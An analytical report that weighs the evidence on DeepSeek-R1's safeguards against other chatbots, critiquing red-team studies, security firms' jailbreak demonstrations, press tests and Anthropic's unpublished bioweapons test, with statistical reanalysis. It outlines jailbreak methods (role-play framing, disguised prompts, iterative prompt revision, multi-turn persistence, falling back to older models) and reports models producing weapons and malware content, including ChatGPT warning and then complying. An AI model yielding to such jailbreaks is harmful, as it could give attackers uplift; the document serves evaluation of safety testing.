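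Enkrypt AI's toxicity result, a rate of 6.68 percent, requires at least 374 prompts (25 successes out of 374), unless the company averaged several smaller results. If the CBRN test was about that large, the range for R1 and o1 would be roughly 2 to 6. Enkrypt AI's *Configuration Reference*, a guide to its testing software, recommends 100 to 200 prompts for standard testing and 500 to 1,000 for comprehensive testing when customers generate their own prompts. Neither the toxicity rate nor the guide shows how many CBRN prompts the company used in January 2025.

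The formula also treats the prompts as independent and separately drawn for each model. The true range would probably be somewhat narrower if every model received the same prompts, but it would be wider if many prompts were variations on a few questions. Adding prompts would not correct the error from a judge that counted harmless answers as harmful.

### The "11 times" headline

The best-known number from Enkrypt AI's announcement, the headline claim that R1 was "11x More Likely to Generate Harmful Content", came from a different test. TechRadar's *Experts warn DeepSeek is 11 times more dangerous than other AI chatbots* turned this into a claim about danger in general. The figure compares R1 only with o1, on a test of hate speech, self-harm, sexual content and crime. For this test, Enkrypt AI hid its requests inside stories or used a program that kept revising a prompt in response to the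 model's answers. These attacks succeeded against R1 45 percent of the time.

The table sets out all five tests. The R1 figures are Enkrypt AI's own, and the others come from dividing them by its multiples.

| Test | R1 | o1 | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 83% | similar to R1 | about 28% | similar to R1 |
| Malicious code | 78% | about 17% | about 31% | about 62% |
| Harmful content | 45% | about 4% | about 7.5% | about 18% |
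| CBRN | 13% | about 4% | about 4% | about 6.5% |
| Toxicity | 6.7% | about 2.7% | almost 0% | about 1.5% |

R1 did better on CBRN than on any other test except toxicity. The headline also used the largest multiple in the report. On the same harmful-content test, R1's rate was only 2.5 times that of GPT-4o, which far more people were using.

The choice of comparison models also made R1 look worse. Enkrypt AI's public safety leaderboard lists Claude 3 Opus as the safest model. The leaderboard had more than 100 models at the time of the report, and a post that Enkrypt AI (2025) published on the day of the press release put R1 in 69th place. More than 30 models therefore ranked as riskier overall than R1, but the announcement included none of them.

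In the same post, Enkrypt AI offered a free download of one of the small distilled versions of R1, which it had retrained, with CBRN risk reduced by 69 percent. It recommended combining this model with its own product, Enkrypt AI Guardrails, which it said could block 99 percent of attacks. The company created the training data from its red-teaming results, then measured the improvement with the same kind of test. A model can improve on such a test without becoming equally resistant to unfamiliar attacks. The company also had a commercial reason to publicize R1's weaknesses, and nobody else can check how serious those weaknesses were without the missing details.

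### The October 2025 study

Enkrypt AI documented a later CBRN test much better. In *Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models* (2025), Kumar, Birur and colleagues tested ten models on 200 prompts of their own and 180 from an existing collection, FORTRESS. All five researchers worked for the company and presented the study at a workshop of NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference.

The researchers used 200 prompts, 50 each on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and no longer included hacking. A quarter of the prompts asked for facts, and the rest asked for instructions, new ideas or guidance on synthesis. Each model received every prompt in three forms: a direct request, a disguised version meant to get past keyword filters, and a role-play jailbreak. The researchers reached every model through an API, with the temperature set to 0.

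Two people classified each answer as safe or unsafe and as one of eight more detailed types, such as a plain refusal or harmful instructions with a warning attached. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.87, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers then settled the disagreements by arbitration.

The study tested ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Cohere, Meta and Mistral, and none from DeepSeek. GPT-4o was the only model also in the January report. The study therefore gives no rate for R1, but it helps in interpreting the rate in the January report.

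On the 200 prompts, the median success rate across the ten models was 33.8 percent for direct requests, 51.5 percent for disguised ones and 86.0 percent for the role-play jailbreak. R1's 13 percent in January was lower than even the median for direct requests. It was also lower than the 27 percent for direct requests to GPT-4.1, a newer OpenAI model. But the January test used different prompts and probably different judging, so the comparison doesn't show that R1 was better guarded than GPT-4.1, and the 13 percent is hard to interpret without knowing the questions behind it.

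The increase from direct requests to jailbreaks also suggests that 13 percent could be too low an estimate of what a determined person could get from R1. Kumar and colleagues argue that tests made up only of direct requests substantially underestimate a model's vulnerability. If the January test consisted mostly of direct requests, their argument applies equally to the rates for R1, o1 and the other models.

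The study is a better measure of how readily DeepSeek-R1 answers harmful prompts than of how dangerous its answers are. An answer counted as unsafe even if it only repeated harmful content from the prompt. The researchers did not describe the raters' expertise in chemistry or biology, or report checking whether the instructions in the answers would work. They understandably kept the full set of prompts private to prevent misuse, but this stops outsiders from repeating the test.

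The paper also shows signs of carelessness. Its reference list credits WMDP to three people who did not write it, including Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Enkrypt AI's own summary, *A red team study on CBRN capabilities among frontier models*, gives success rates of 38.2 percent for direct requests and 81.7 percent for role-play attacks, while the paper gives 33.8 and 86.0 percent. The paper's figures are medians, so the summary may use averages, but it does not explain the difference.

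## What security firms and journalists got R1 to write

Cisco and Enkrypt AI each reported a success rate, but most of the other early testers reported individual answers. The security firms KELA, Unit 42, CalypsoAI and Adversa AI, and later The Wall Street Journal, described answers from R1 or a related DeepSeek model, usually obtained after a jailbreak. The most alarming was a plan for an attack with a biological weapon. Readers could see some of the answers in screenshots, but they had to rely on the tester's description for nearly all the biological and chemical ones.

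### Four security firms

On 27 January 2025, KELA claimed to have jailbroken R1 into giving "detailed instructions for creating toxins and explosive devices". The screenshots in its post show other answers, including advice on laundering money, code for stealing saved passwords and a ten-step table on building an attack drone. The post mentions the toxins only in its introduction and in one later sentence, which calls them "untraceable". KELA did not name them, print any part of the answer or say who had judged the instructions. Two days later, Meyer attributed the claim to KELA in Fortune.

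KELA's other results give a reason for doubt. KELA could recognize the chatbot's table of OpenAI employees as false because DeepSeek has no access to OpenAI's internal data. An invented toxin recipe would be much harder to recognize, especially for a firm that specializes in cybercrime. KELA had asked the chatbot to use its web search for the drone request, so the drone table may largely repeat pages that anyone could find.

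The age of KELA's jailbreaks is better evidence against R1. One had worked on ChatGPT in early 2023 and still worked on R1, although KELA noted that its original wording no longer worked on GPT-4 or GPT-4o. DeepSeek could easily have tried a jailbreak that had circulated for two years, so its success against R1 suggests that the company did little testing of this kind before release. GPT-4o was still vulnerable to other methods, since Cisco's program succeeded against it on 43 of 50 requests.

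KELA also argued that R1's visible reasoning helps attackers, who can study it for weak points and adjust their prompts. The claim is plausible, but KELA supported it with screenshots of the reasoning and did not test whether hiding the reasoning made attacks harder.

Unit 42's *Recent Jailbreaks Demonstrate Emerging Threat to DeepSeek* describes its tests more fully. It does not report any answer about a biological or chemical weapon. The closest was a guide to making a Molotov cocktail, a crude petrol bomb. Unit 42 published a screenshot of the guide with several sections blurred, and wrote that the instructions required no specialized knowledge or equipment. That is plausible for a Molotov cocktail, but it also means the answer adds little to what people can already find out. The researchers said they had also obtained restricted information about drug production, hate speech and violence,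 but they showed none of it.

Unit 42's report shows how an answer can change over a conversation. When the researchers first asked about malware, the model gave a general overview that they considered too vague to use. They kept asking, and it eventually supplied code. A tester who stopped after the first reply would have recorded a partial success for the safeguards. Unit 42 wrote of "significant bypass rates" but did not say how many conversations it had held or how many had failed to bypass the safeguards.

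Sam Rubin, a senior vice president at Unit 42, went further in comments to the Journal. Tech Monitor, a technology news site, quoted him as saying that the team had jailbroken DeepSeek "at a much faster rate" than other models and had noted "the absence of minimum guardrails". Yet the first screenshot in Unit 42's report shows a DeepSeek model refusing a direct request for a phishing email. Rubin may have meant that the team got past such refusals almost immediately, which would fit the rest of the report. The report gives no times or numbers of attempts to support the claim about speed, and no results for other companies' models.

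Unit 42's examples also came from a distilled model, but Axios' *DeepSeek's models are easier to manipulate than U.S. counterparts, research finds* (2025) attributed the Molotov cocktail instructions to R1 itself.

CalypsoAI's result is the least substantial of the four. According to Tech Monitor, the firm got R1 to give advice on evading law enforcement, a subject unrelated to biology or chemistry. The article includes no excerpt and no count of attempts.

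Adversa AI's *DeepSeek Jailbreak's*, a post of 31 January, presents four types of jailbreak with a screenshot for each. According to Gizmodo, the answers covered making a bomb, extracting the psychedelic drug DMT, hacking government databases and hot-wiring a car. Adversa AI called the DMT instructions the most detailed it had seen from any model, but it did not show the other models' answers or mention having a chemist check R1's. Such a request would fall under HarmBench's category for chemical and biological weapons and drugs, although DMT is not a weapon.

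Adversa AI was more modest about its results than the other firms. It wrote that it was not looking for new attacks and that its assessment was "not an exhaustive ranking". It concluded only that R1 might have had less safety work than its American rivals.

| Firm | Closest result to a biological or chemical weapon | What readers could see of it |
|---|---|---|
| KELA | Instructions for "untraceable toxins" | A mention in the text |
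| Unit 42 | Instructions for an incendiary device, and information on drug production | A partly blurred screenshot of the first, nothing of the second |
| CalypsoAI | None reported | Not applicable |
| Adversa AI | Instructions for extracting an illegal drug | A screenshot of one part |

KELA was the only one of the four firms to claim a result about toxins, and it published nothing that would let a toxicologist assess the claim.

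### The Wall Street Journal's test

Sam Schechner's story for the Journal appeared about three weeks after R1's release. Both the newspaper and "AI safety experts" had tested the chatbot, according to the notes to a podcast about the story, The Wall Street Journal's *Dangerous Content Can Be Coaxed From DeepSeek* (2025).

R1 did refuse some direct requests. When the Journal asked it to describe the Holocaust as a hoax, it replied that the premise was "not only factually incorrect but also deeply harmful", according to Tech Monitor. It also referred people who asked about suicide to emergency hotlines. DeepSeek's safety training therefore had some effect, despite Rubin's remark about the absence of minimum guardrails.

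After jailbreaks got past these safeguards, R1 designed a social media campaign to promote self-harm among teenagers and wrote an antisemitic manifesto, a phishing email with malware and a plan for a biological attack. Ukrainska Pravda's *DeepSeek R1 is more vulnerable to manipulation than other AI models* (2025) lists the biological attack instructions among the results of the newspaper's own test, so the reporter, not an outside expert, probably obtained them.

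The origin of the other biological answer, instructions for modifying bird flu, is less clear. Telecomlive's *China’s DeepSeek is the ‘most dangerous’ chatbot, warn security researchers* mentions it and credits the findings generally to "AI safety experts". That phrase could also cover the newspaper's own results, since the same sentence lists the self-harm campaign. Tech Monitor does not mention bird flu. An outside expert or the reporter may have obtained the instructions, and they may even have been part of the attack plan.

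It would help to know who read the answers, because a virologist could have judged whether the instructions made scientific sense and a technology reporter probably could not. None of these accounts mentions a biologist who checked either answer. The words "plan" and "instructions" could describe a page of generalities as well as a laboratory procedure. Tech Monitor quotes a few lines from the self-harm campaign, enough to show that it was vile and usable, but nothing from the biological plan.

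The Journal also tried ChatGPT, which refused. Tech Edition's *DeepSeek’s R1 model was found to be highly vulnerable to jailbreaking* (2025) says the prompts were the same, while Tech Monitor calls them "similar" and adds that other Western models also refused. Even with identical prompts, the comparison would favour ChatGPT, because a tester who looks for jailbreaks that work on R1 and then tries them on ChatGPT has selected for R1's weaknesses. An even-handed test would put as much effort into finding jailbreaks for ChatGPT. Cisco's program came closer, because it searched for jailbreaks against each model, and it usually succeeded against GPT-4o too.

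DeepSeek did not respond when Axios asked about the security firms' findings. Tech Monitor reported that DeepSeek was one of 17 Chinese firms that signed a public safety commitment with a government ministry in late 2024, which included a pledge to carry out safety testing.

### How much one answer proves

A single harmful answer from a chatbot proves only that the model can produce one, because its answers depend on the exact wording of the prompt and often on chance. Security firms brought to chatbots a habit from conventional computer security, where one working attack is enough to prove that a flaw exists and will usually work again until someone fixes the flaw.

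A single hazardous answer disproves any claim that a model never gives one, and it gives the developer something specific to fix. How much it reveals about the model's usual behaviour depends on how many times the tester tried, because the chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the chance of success on each attempt.

The table shows the chance that a tester gets at least one harmful answer to publish from each of two hypothetical models, one that gives harmful answers on 2 percent of attempts and another that does so on 50 percent.

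| Attempts | Model that gives in 2% of the time | Model that gives in 50% of the time | Ratio of the two chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 50% | 25 |
| 10 | 18% | 99.9% | 5.5 |
| 100 | 87% | almost 100% | 1.15 |

A harmful answer on the first attempt is strong evidence of a weakly guarded model, because the weak model is 25 times as likely as the other to produce it. After 100 attempts, a screenshot of such an answer barely helps tell the two models apart. The four firms did not publish how many attempts they made.

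There are other reasons to think that the testers did not need many attempts to jailbreak R1. Several teams succeeded within days, using different kinds of jailbreaks, some of them about two years old, and Cisco reported 50 successes out of 50. The demonstrations are therefore credible evidence that R1 was easy to jailbreak. They are much weaker evidence that it was easier to jailbreak than its rivals, since nobody reported searching equally hard for jailbreaks against the other models. They provide almost no evidence about whether the biological and chemical answers were accurate.

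### NBC News and OpenAI's models

Journalists later got comparable material from American models. In October 2025, NBC News' *ChatGPT safety systems can be bypassed to get weapons instructions* reported that a single jailbreak had drawn hundreds of answers from four OpenAI models. The answers included instructions on making explosives, using chemical agents to maximize suffering, disguising a biological weapon and building a nuclear bomb. Unlike the Journal, NBC News counted how often the jailbreak worked.

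| OpenAI model | How often the jailbreak worked |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b | 243 of 250 attempts (97.2%) |
| o4-mini | 93% |
| GPT-5-mini | 49% |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 20 attempts |

The questions also covered crimes such as bank fraud, so these rates are not for biological and chemical requests alone. NBC News did not give the number of attempts for o4-mini or GPT-5-mini either. It presumably chose this jailbreak because it worked on OpenAI's models, which makes the high rates less surprising.

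The two gpt-oss models are the closest American equivalents of R1, because anyone can download them. When OpenAI announced them, it said that safety was "of particular importance for open models". One simple jailbreak worked on them 97 percent of the time, which is similar to R1's result in Cisco's test, although the two tests used different attacks and questions.

GPT-5, the flagship model, refused all 20 attempts, but that is a small sample. The method that gave a lower bound of 93 percent for R1 gives an upper bound of 1 − 0.025^(1/20), or about 17 percent, for this jailbreak's success rate against GPT-5. ChatGPT also switched free users from GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini after ten messages in five hours, so a user whom GPT-5 had refused could keep sending messages until they reached GPT-5-mini, where the jailbreak worked about half the time.

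The jailbreak that worked on OpenAI's models failed when NBC News tried it on the latest major versions of Claude, Gemini, Llama and Grok. All four declined to answer questions about biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. In the Journal's test eight months earlier, DeepSeek's model had complied with a jailbreak and OpenAI's had refused. The two results suggest that a jailbreak found on one company's models may fail on another's. That failure is little evidence of how the second company's models would fare against a jailbreak designed for them, so neither test shows that R1 or OpenAI's models were uniquely unsafe.

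NBC News also asked Stef Batalis, a biotechnology research fellow at Georgetown University, to review ten answers from gpt-oss-120b about creating biological weapons. The R1 testers had not reported having a specialist review answers. Many individual steps looked right, but the model seemed to have pieced them together from separate sources, and anyone who followed them from start to finish would probably fail. All ten answers would probably count as successful attacks under HarmBench's judging rule, though perhaps none would under a rule that required working instructions.

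### The New York Times transcripts

On 29 April 2026, The New York Times published a longer investigation. In The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), scientists who test chatbots for dangerous biological answers shared more than a dozen conversations. Several involved the best-known American products:

- OpenAI's ChatGPT discussed how to spread biological material from the air over a city.
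- Google's Gemini ranked animal diseases by the economic damage they could do to livestock farming.
- Anthropic's Claude gave a recipe for a new toxin to sterilize rodents.
- Google's Deep Research, a tool that writes long reports, produced 8,000 words of instructions for making a virus that had once caused a pandemic.

These outputs sound at least as serious as those the Journal attributed to R1, but they have the same weaknesses as evidence. Scientists who were already worried about the subject chose which conversations to share, and the article does not report how many attempts produced nothing of interest. The article shows that leading American models could produce such text more than a year after R1's release, but it gives no basis for ranking them against R1.

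In one conversation, ChatGPT repeatedly warned about the dangers of the request and said it would not help model the spread of biological material because the information would be too easy to misuse. It then modelled the spread of pollen over a large city. A program that searched for refusal phrases would have wrongly marked this conversation as a refusal.

Older models were another weak point. When the Times asked Claude about a crop disease, the newest version refused and suggested switching to a previous one, which then described the conditions in which the disease does the most damage. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, said the company offered the older model intentionally because older models were less likely to provide harmful information. Unlike R1, whose weights nobody can recall, the older Claude model could have been withdrawn, but Anthropic had chosen to keep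 it available.

### Checking answers that nobody should publish

All of these testers could have helped someone carry out an attack by publishing a dangerous answer in full, but if they withheld it, readers had to trust them. Unit 42 blurred its screenshots. NBC News kept its jailbreak secret because OpenAI appeared not to have fixed the problem in several models. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who had tested a chatbot for its developer, told the Times that the chatbot had explained how to make a pathogen resist treatment and where to release it. He asked the newspaper not to name the pathogen, and a confidentiality agreement prevented him from naming the chatbot.

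Such caution is sensible, but it keeps readers from telling serious findings from empty ones. They cannot tell, for example, whether the answer about toxins that KELA got from R1 was accurate or confidently made up. Outsiders also cannot settle a dispute between a tester who calls an answer dangerous and a company that calls it harmless.

Private review by experts avoids much of this problem. The Times showed its transcripts to seven specialists in virology and biosecurity and printed some of their opinions without the details. Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security called some of the proposed ways of spreading infection "remarkably creative and realistic". The scientist who had obtained the virus instructions, who asked to remain anonymous, said they were not entirely accurate but could still have significantly helped someone with malicious intent. The R1 demonstrations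 lack such judgements of their content. The security firms and the Journal could have arranged a similar review with little effort, since Batalis needed to read only ten answers to find their main weakness.

In 2023, Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked ChatGPT to help him assemble a dangerous pathogen. It gave accurate instructions, including which materials to buy. Esvelt put the unassembled pieces in test tubes, and a colleague took them to a meeting at the White House. The pieces were much better evidence of accuracy than a screenshot. But Esvelt already knew how to do such work, so they could not show whether the chatbot would have helped a beginner.

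Esvelt, who has consulted for both Anthropic and OpenAI, defended publicity, arguing that companies can't fix problems no expert has warned them about. But he withheld some conversations because he considered them too dangerous to share.

### The developers' reply

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all told the Times that the conversations did not contain enough detail for someone to cause harm. Esvelt thought a biologist could adapt the rodent toxin to people fairly easily. Sanderford disagreed, saying that "producing plausible-sounding text" was very different from "giving someone what they'd need to act". An OpenAI spokesperson said much the same of the ChatGPT conversation. Google's biologists decided that the Gemini conversations Esvelt had shared contained only harmless public information, but the company said its newest models would no longer answer the "more serious" requests, including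 the one for the virus instructions.

The companies have an obvious interest in saying this, and so does the Times, which is suing OpenAI over copyright. The argument is still a good one. Batalis's review supports it directly, because she found steps that looked correct but would probably fail in combination. It also applies to R1 as much as to American models like Claude, so if it holds, a plausible but unchecked plan from R1 does not show that the model is dangerous. Amodei took a similar position on R1 in the week before the Journal's story.

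The reply is weaker for users who already have training. Gustavo Palacios, a virus expert at Mount Sinai in New York, compared making a virus to taking apart and reassembling a Swiss watch, which a do-it-yourself enthusiast could not do. He was more concerned about experienced people using AI. Jens Kuhn, a specialist in biological weapons, said the hard part for them is often turning a virus into a weapon, and thought that conversations about logistics could help skilled biologists refine their plans. A trained user can also spot and correct errors that would defeat a beginner, so an answer with mistakes may be useless to most people and still save an expert some time.

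Seth Donoughe of SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, told NBC News that having a patient expert who answers every question is more useful than having none, even though carrying out an attack remains very difficult. A small study that Anthropic commissioned in 2025 gives this some support. Groups of eight to ten people without scientific training had two days to plan how to make or acquire a biological weapon, some with only the internet and others with Claude Opus 4 as well. Neither group produced a plan that would clearly have caused mass casualties, but the group with Claude did somewhat better.

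People have also asked chatbots such questions outside these tests. In August 2025, police in the Indian state of Gujarat arrested a doctor whom they accused of trying to extract the poison ricin for an attack. The lead investigator told the Times that the doctor had sought advice from ChatGPT and Google's AI-powered search. OpenAI replied that, according to public reports, the information he sought was already online. CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) describes a later Wall Street Journal investigation, which found that hundreds of users around the world had asked ChatGPT how to make and use biological weapons.

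## Anthropic's unpublished test on biological weapons questions

Anthropic tested R1 on questions about biological weapons soon after the model's release but has never published the questions or the answers. Almost everything the public knows about the test comes from four statements the company made between February and September 2025, three of them to the US government. Anthropic had an advantage over the security firms and The Wall Street Journal because it already ran regular tests for biological risk and worked with biosecurity specialists.

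### Four statements in seven months

Dario Amodei made the first statement about the test in his podcast interview with Schneider. A month later, Anthropic (2025) described it in a letter to the White House science office. The first numbers appeared in an addendum to *Testimony of Jack Clark* (Clark, 2025), the written statement that Clark, an Anthropic co-founder and its head of policy, gave to a House of Representatives committee on competition with China. He repeated them in September in *Questions for the Record* (Clark, 2025), his written answers to members' questions.

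| Date in 2025 | Audience | R1's safeguards | R1's dangerous abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 February | Podcast listeners | "absolutely no blocks whatsoever" | Current models not "literally dangerous in this way" |
| 6 March | White House science office | R1 answered most questions, even plainly malicious ones | No direct national security-relevant capabilities |
| 25 June | House committee | R1 models rarely refused; R1-0528 refused 4 of 24 questions | About six months behind the best US models on some tests |
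| 10 September | The same committee | R1 models frequently complied; same 4 of 24 | No materially new national security risks |

Anthropic first said that DeepSeek-R1 had no blocks at all. When it later gave more detail, it reported a refusal rate of one in six, though its view of the danger hardly changed.

The only published counts are for R1-0528, the May 2025 version. Anthropic has described the results for the original R1, which caused the alarm in early 2025, only with words such as "most" and "rarely".

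### What Anthropic counted as harm

As Amodei described them, the company's tests check whether a model gives information about biological weapons that people can't find on Google or easily find in textbooks. These tests are much closer to the real concern than HarmBench's standard requests, many of which a search engine can probably answer.

The wording of the questions also makes the result more serious. According to the March letter, R1 answered most questions about biological weaponization even when they were "formulated with a clearly malicious intent". Such requests should be the easiest for refusal training to catch. Anthropic did not mention using a jailbreak, so its testers apparently asked the questions directly.

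Clark described the 24 questions in the later test as expert-level questions about biological weaponization that experts had rated as concerning. He did not say whether the questions were hard to answer with Google, as Amodei's standard required, or whether they stated a malicious purpose.

The experts also rated only the questions, so even a completely wrong answer would not have counted as a refusal. Wrong answers are especially likely with rare information, because a model's training data probably contains little text about it.

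Anthropic's published accounts of its tests on Claude give some idea of how the unpublished test works. One of the Claude tests has 33 questions about biological weapons, written by Deloitte consultants with experience in biosecurity. Outside experts mark each answer by hand against a guide for that question, then compare it with answers from people with science degrees, people with degrees in the relevant field and people with doctorates in it. The 24 questions in the unpublished test may be the most worrying of these 33, but Anthropic has not said so.

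Even experts find such answers hard to mark consistently, a problem that counting refusals avoids. In February 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had beaten the human experts on 17 of the 33 questions. In May, it gave the same model's score as 18 and wrote that the test had "low scoring reliability due to human grading".

Anthropic does not run its own tests on chemical weapons, because it prioritizes biological ones. Its findings on R1 therefore cover only biological weapons.

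### The 24 questions

R1-0528 refused 4 of the 24 questions. One Claude 4 model refused 13 and another refused 12. Clark didn't say which model had which count, but the Claude 4 models at the time were Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. The table treats every question a model did not refuse as answered.

| Model | Refused | Answered | Share answered | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-0528 | 4 | 20 | 83% | 63–95% |
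| One Claude 4 model | 13 | 11 | 46% | 26–67% |
| The other Claude 4 model | 12 | 12 | 50% | 29–71% |

The ranges are wide because 24 is a small number, and R1-0528's range overlaps with both of the others. Overlapping ranges do not rule out a real difference, though, and Fisher's exact test is a better way to check for one. R1-0528 and the first Claude model gave 48 responses between them, of which 17 were refusals. If chance alone had distributed those 17 refusals between the two models, the probability of a split at least as uneven as 4 and 13 would be

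*p* = 2 × Σ C(24, *k*) × C(24, 17 − *k*) ÷ C(48, 17) ≈ 0.015

The sum runs over *k* from 0 to 4, and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. Chance would produce a gap this large about 1.5 percent of the time for the first Claude model and, by the same calculation, about 3 percent of the time for the second.

Fisher's test treats the questions as two separate sets of 24, but all three models apparently received the same questions, so a paired test would be more suitable. A paired test of two models uses only the questions that one refused and the other answered. Clark did not publish which questions each model refused, but the totals limit the possibilities.

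If the first Claude model also refused all four of the questions that R1-0528 refused, then Claude alone refused nine questions and R1-0528 alone refused none. If the models were equally likely to refuse, this would be like nine coin tosses all landing the same way, which has a probability of 2 × (1/2)⁹, or about 0.004. At the other extreme, if Claude answered all four, then Claude alone refused 13 questions and R1-0528 alone refused 4. The probability of a split at least that uneven is 0.049.

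| Comparison | Fisher's test | Paired test, greatest overlap in refusals | Paired test, no overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 refusals against 13 | 0.015 | 0.004 | 0.049 |
| 4 refusals against 12 | 0.03 | 0.008 | 0.077 |

The true values are probably near the lower end, since every model is likely to refuse the most blatant questions. R1-0528 was therefore very probably less guarded than either Claude model on questions of this kind. Anthropic could settle the exact figure without revealing anything about biology by publishing a 24-row list that showed only which models refused each question.

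Clark also wrote that R1-0528 fell well below an "expected 50% refusal threshold". The result supports this, since a model that refused half of all such questions would refuse four or fewer out of 24 only about once in 1,300 tests.

The threshold is harder to defend, because Clark did not explain who chose it, when or why. One Claude model met it exactly and the other passed by one question. If Anthropic chose the threshold after seeing those results, it merely describes how Claude behaves. Even if the company set it beforehand, 50 percent seems low for questions that experts find concerning. Perhaps many of the questions also have legitimate uses, such as in vaccine research, and Anthropic did not want Claude to refuse them all. In that case, some of R1-0528's 20 answers would be no cause for alarm.

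Clark also did not say how many times the testers asked each question, how they classified partial refusals, or whether any filters outside the models were active. Anthropic had released Opus 4 with stricter protections than its earlier models, and these could have added to Claude's refusals. DeepSeek's filter could also have added to R1-0528's refusals if the testers used DeepSeek's own service.

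### Claims that went beyond the figures

Amodei's phrase "absolutely no blocks whatsoever" does not fit the four refusals. The versions differ, and DeepSeek may have strengthened the safeguards in May, so this is not a direct contradiction. But Anthropic wrote in its March letter that the original R1 had answered "most" of the questions, so it must have refused some unless it simply failed to answer the rest. The Wall Street Journal also got refusals from DeepSeek's chatbot, though on other subjects. Amodei was speaking in an interview and probably exaggerated a finding that R1 hardly ever refused.

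He also said that DeepSeek's model had done "the worst of basically any model we'd ever tested". Anthropic has published no figures that would let anyone check this. Its only comparison is between R1-0528 and two of its own models, which it had trained specifically to be careful about biological weapons. In Cisco's test, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 did nearly as badly as R1, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much better. Other developers' models might show the same pattern on Anthropic's 24 questions, but the company has not reported their results.

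At the June hearing, Clark made a stronger claim aloud than in his prepared statement. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi displayed a request for a blog post promoting eating disorders, which Claude had refused and DeepSeek had answered. Clark agreed that this was unacceptable and added that DeepSeek tests its models for agreement with Chinese Communist Party doctrine and "does not do safety interventions beyond that". DeepSeek's account of R1's safety training contradicts this claim, and the four refusals in Clark's addendum are hard to reconcile with it. In his prepared statement, Clark had called party doctrine "the main area where we see evidence of intervention", which allows for interventions in other areas.

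The figures might have prompted a question about this, but the hearing transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, 2025), does not mention them.

Representative Haley Stevens exaggerated in the other direction. In a written question to Clark, she contrasted R1 with American models like Claude, which she said "consistently refuse those same requests". Clark's reply gave the Claude models' refusals as 13 and 12, which means they had answered 11 and 12 of the questions, or about half. He did not point out that this contradicted Stevens's claim. Because he reported only refusals, a reader could easily notice that Claude had refused three times as often as R1-0528 and overlook how often Claude had answered.

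### How capable R1 was

Clark gave no accuracy scores for the 24 questions, but he did report results from other biology tests. On a group of tests about designing and acquiring pandemic pathogens, the models scored as follows, out of 100:

- Original R1: about 17
- R1-0528: about 22
- Claude Sonnet 3.7: about 50
- Claude Sonnet 4: over 80

The models that most readily answered hazardous questions scored lowest on these tests. On most of the other biodefence tests, R1-0528 did no better than a Claude model from October 2024.

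These scores support Anthropic's view that R1 was not yet a serious danger, especially when considered with the company's trial in which people planned a biological weapon with or without Claude. Deloitte graded the plans. Anthropic reported that people with only the internet scored 25 percent on average, those who also had Claude Sonnet 4 with its safeguards removed scored 42 percent, and those with Opus 4 scored 63 percent. Every participant's plan contained critical mistakes. Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4 was not capable enough to need the company's stricter protections.

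R1-0528 scored far below Sonnet 4 on the pathogen tests, so it would probably have provided less uplift in a trial like this. Anthropic has not reported running one with any DeepSeek model. Even a good result in the trial would be an imperfect guide to a real attack, which also takes laboratory skills and access to materials.

However, Clark reported that on the hardest questions in one test about biological weaponization, both the Claude and R1 models outperformed human experts, and R1 outperformed the newest Claude models. This test was closer in subject to the 24 questions than the pathogen tests were, so R1-0528's 20 answers were not necessarily poor. Clark did not say how many questions the comparison involved or how large R1's lead was. Refusals might also partly explain the result, since they would lower Claude's score if the testers used its ordinary version. Anthropic says it uses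 versions without safeguards for such tests "when available".

Amodei predicted that models might become dangerous in this way within a year or two, and Anthropic's assessments of its own models fit that prediction fairly well. In May 2025, the company could no longer rule out that Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical training make such weapons. By 2026, it was treating several Claude models as able to give that help, according to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, which examines the company's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1.

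The best reason to take R1's willingness seriously, even if R1 itself could do little harm, is that DeepSeek could release a much more capable model with equally weak safeguards, and anyone could download it. A researcher who had led tests of dangerous capabilities at OpenAI asked in Lawfare what would happen if a "DeepSeek for bioweapons" were widely available. Amodei thought capability mattered more than whether a company released the weights. In his view, a model that is "not that powerful" is no cause for concern whether it is open or closed.

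### Competition and export controls

Anthropic had two reasons to emphasize R1's weaknesses. It sells access to Claude, and businesses can run R1 without paying DeepSeek or Anthropic for a licence. It was also campaigning for tighter limits on sales of advanced chips to China. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic raise alarm over China's Deepseek* pointed out that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had mentioned in its March letter how freely available models might threaten its business.

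All four statements came with a request for export controls. On the podcast, Amodei called for a ban on selling China the H20, a chip Nvidia could still export there. In the March letter, Anthropic gave its findings on R1 and asked for the same ban on the next page. In June, Clark put export controls first among his recommendations. In September, he gave the 24-question result and, in the next paragraph of the same answer, urged Congress to keep DeepSeek from the infrastructure it needed "to surpass U.S. AI developers".

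The test provides little direct support for that policy. Fewer chips might delay DeepSeek's next model, but they would not make it refuse more often or affect the R1 weights that people had already downloaded. Amodei's main argument for the controls, which did not depend on R1's refusals, was that a U.S. lead of about two years would let American companies spend perhaps six months of it making their own models safe.

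The findings better support Anthropic's other request, that the government be able to test new models quickly itself. Clark acknowledged in September that the company's national security expertise was "limited relative to the federal government". Anthropic would have little reason to ask for an independent check if it wanted only to frighten officials about a rival. The US government later tested DeepSeek's models.

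Anthropic's concessions also make its account more believable, though some went against its interests more than others. Saying that R1 posed no new national security risk weakened the case for alarm, but saying that R1 was six months behind meant Anthropic could present its own models as both safer and better. The company gained nothing by admitting that R1 had beaten its newest models on the hardest weaponization questions, or by reporting refusal counts that showed Claude models answering about half of a set of questions that experts found concerning.

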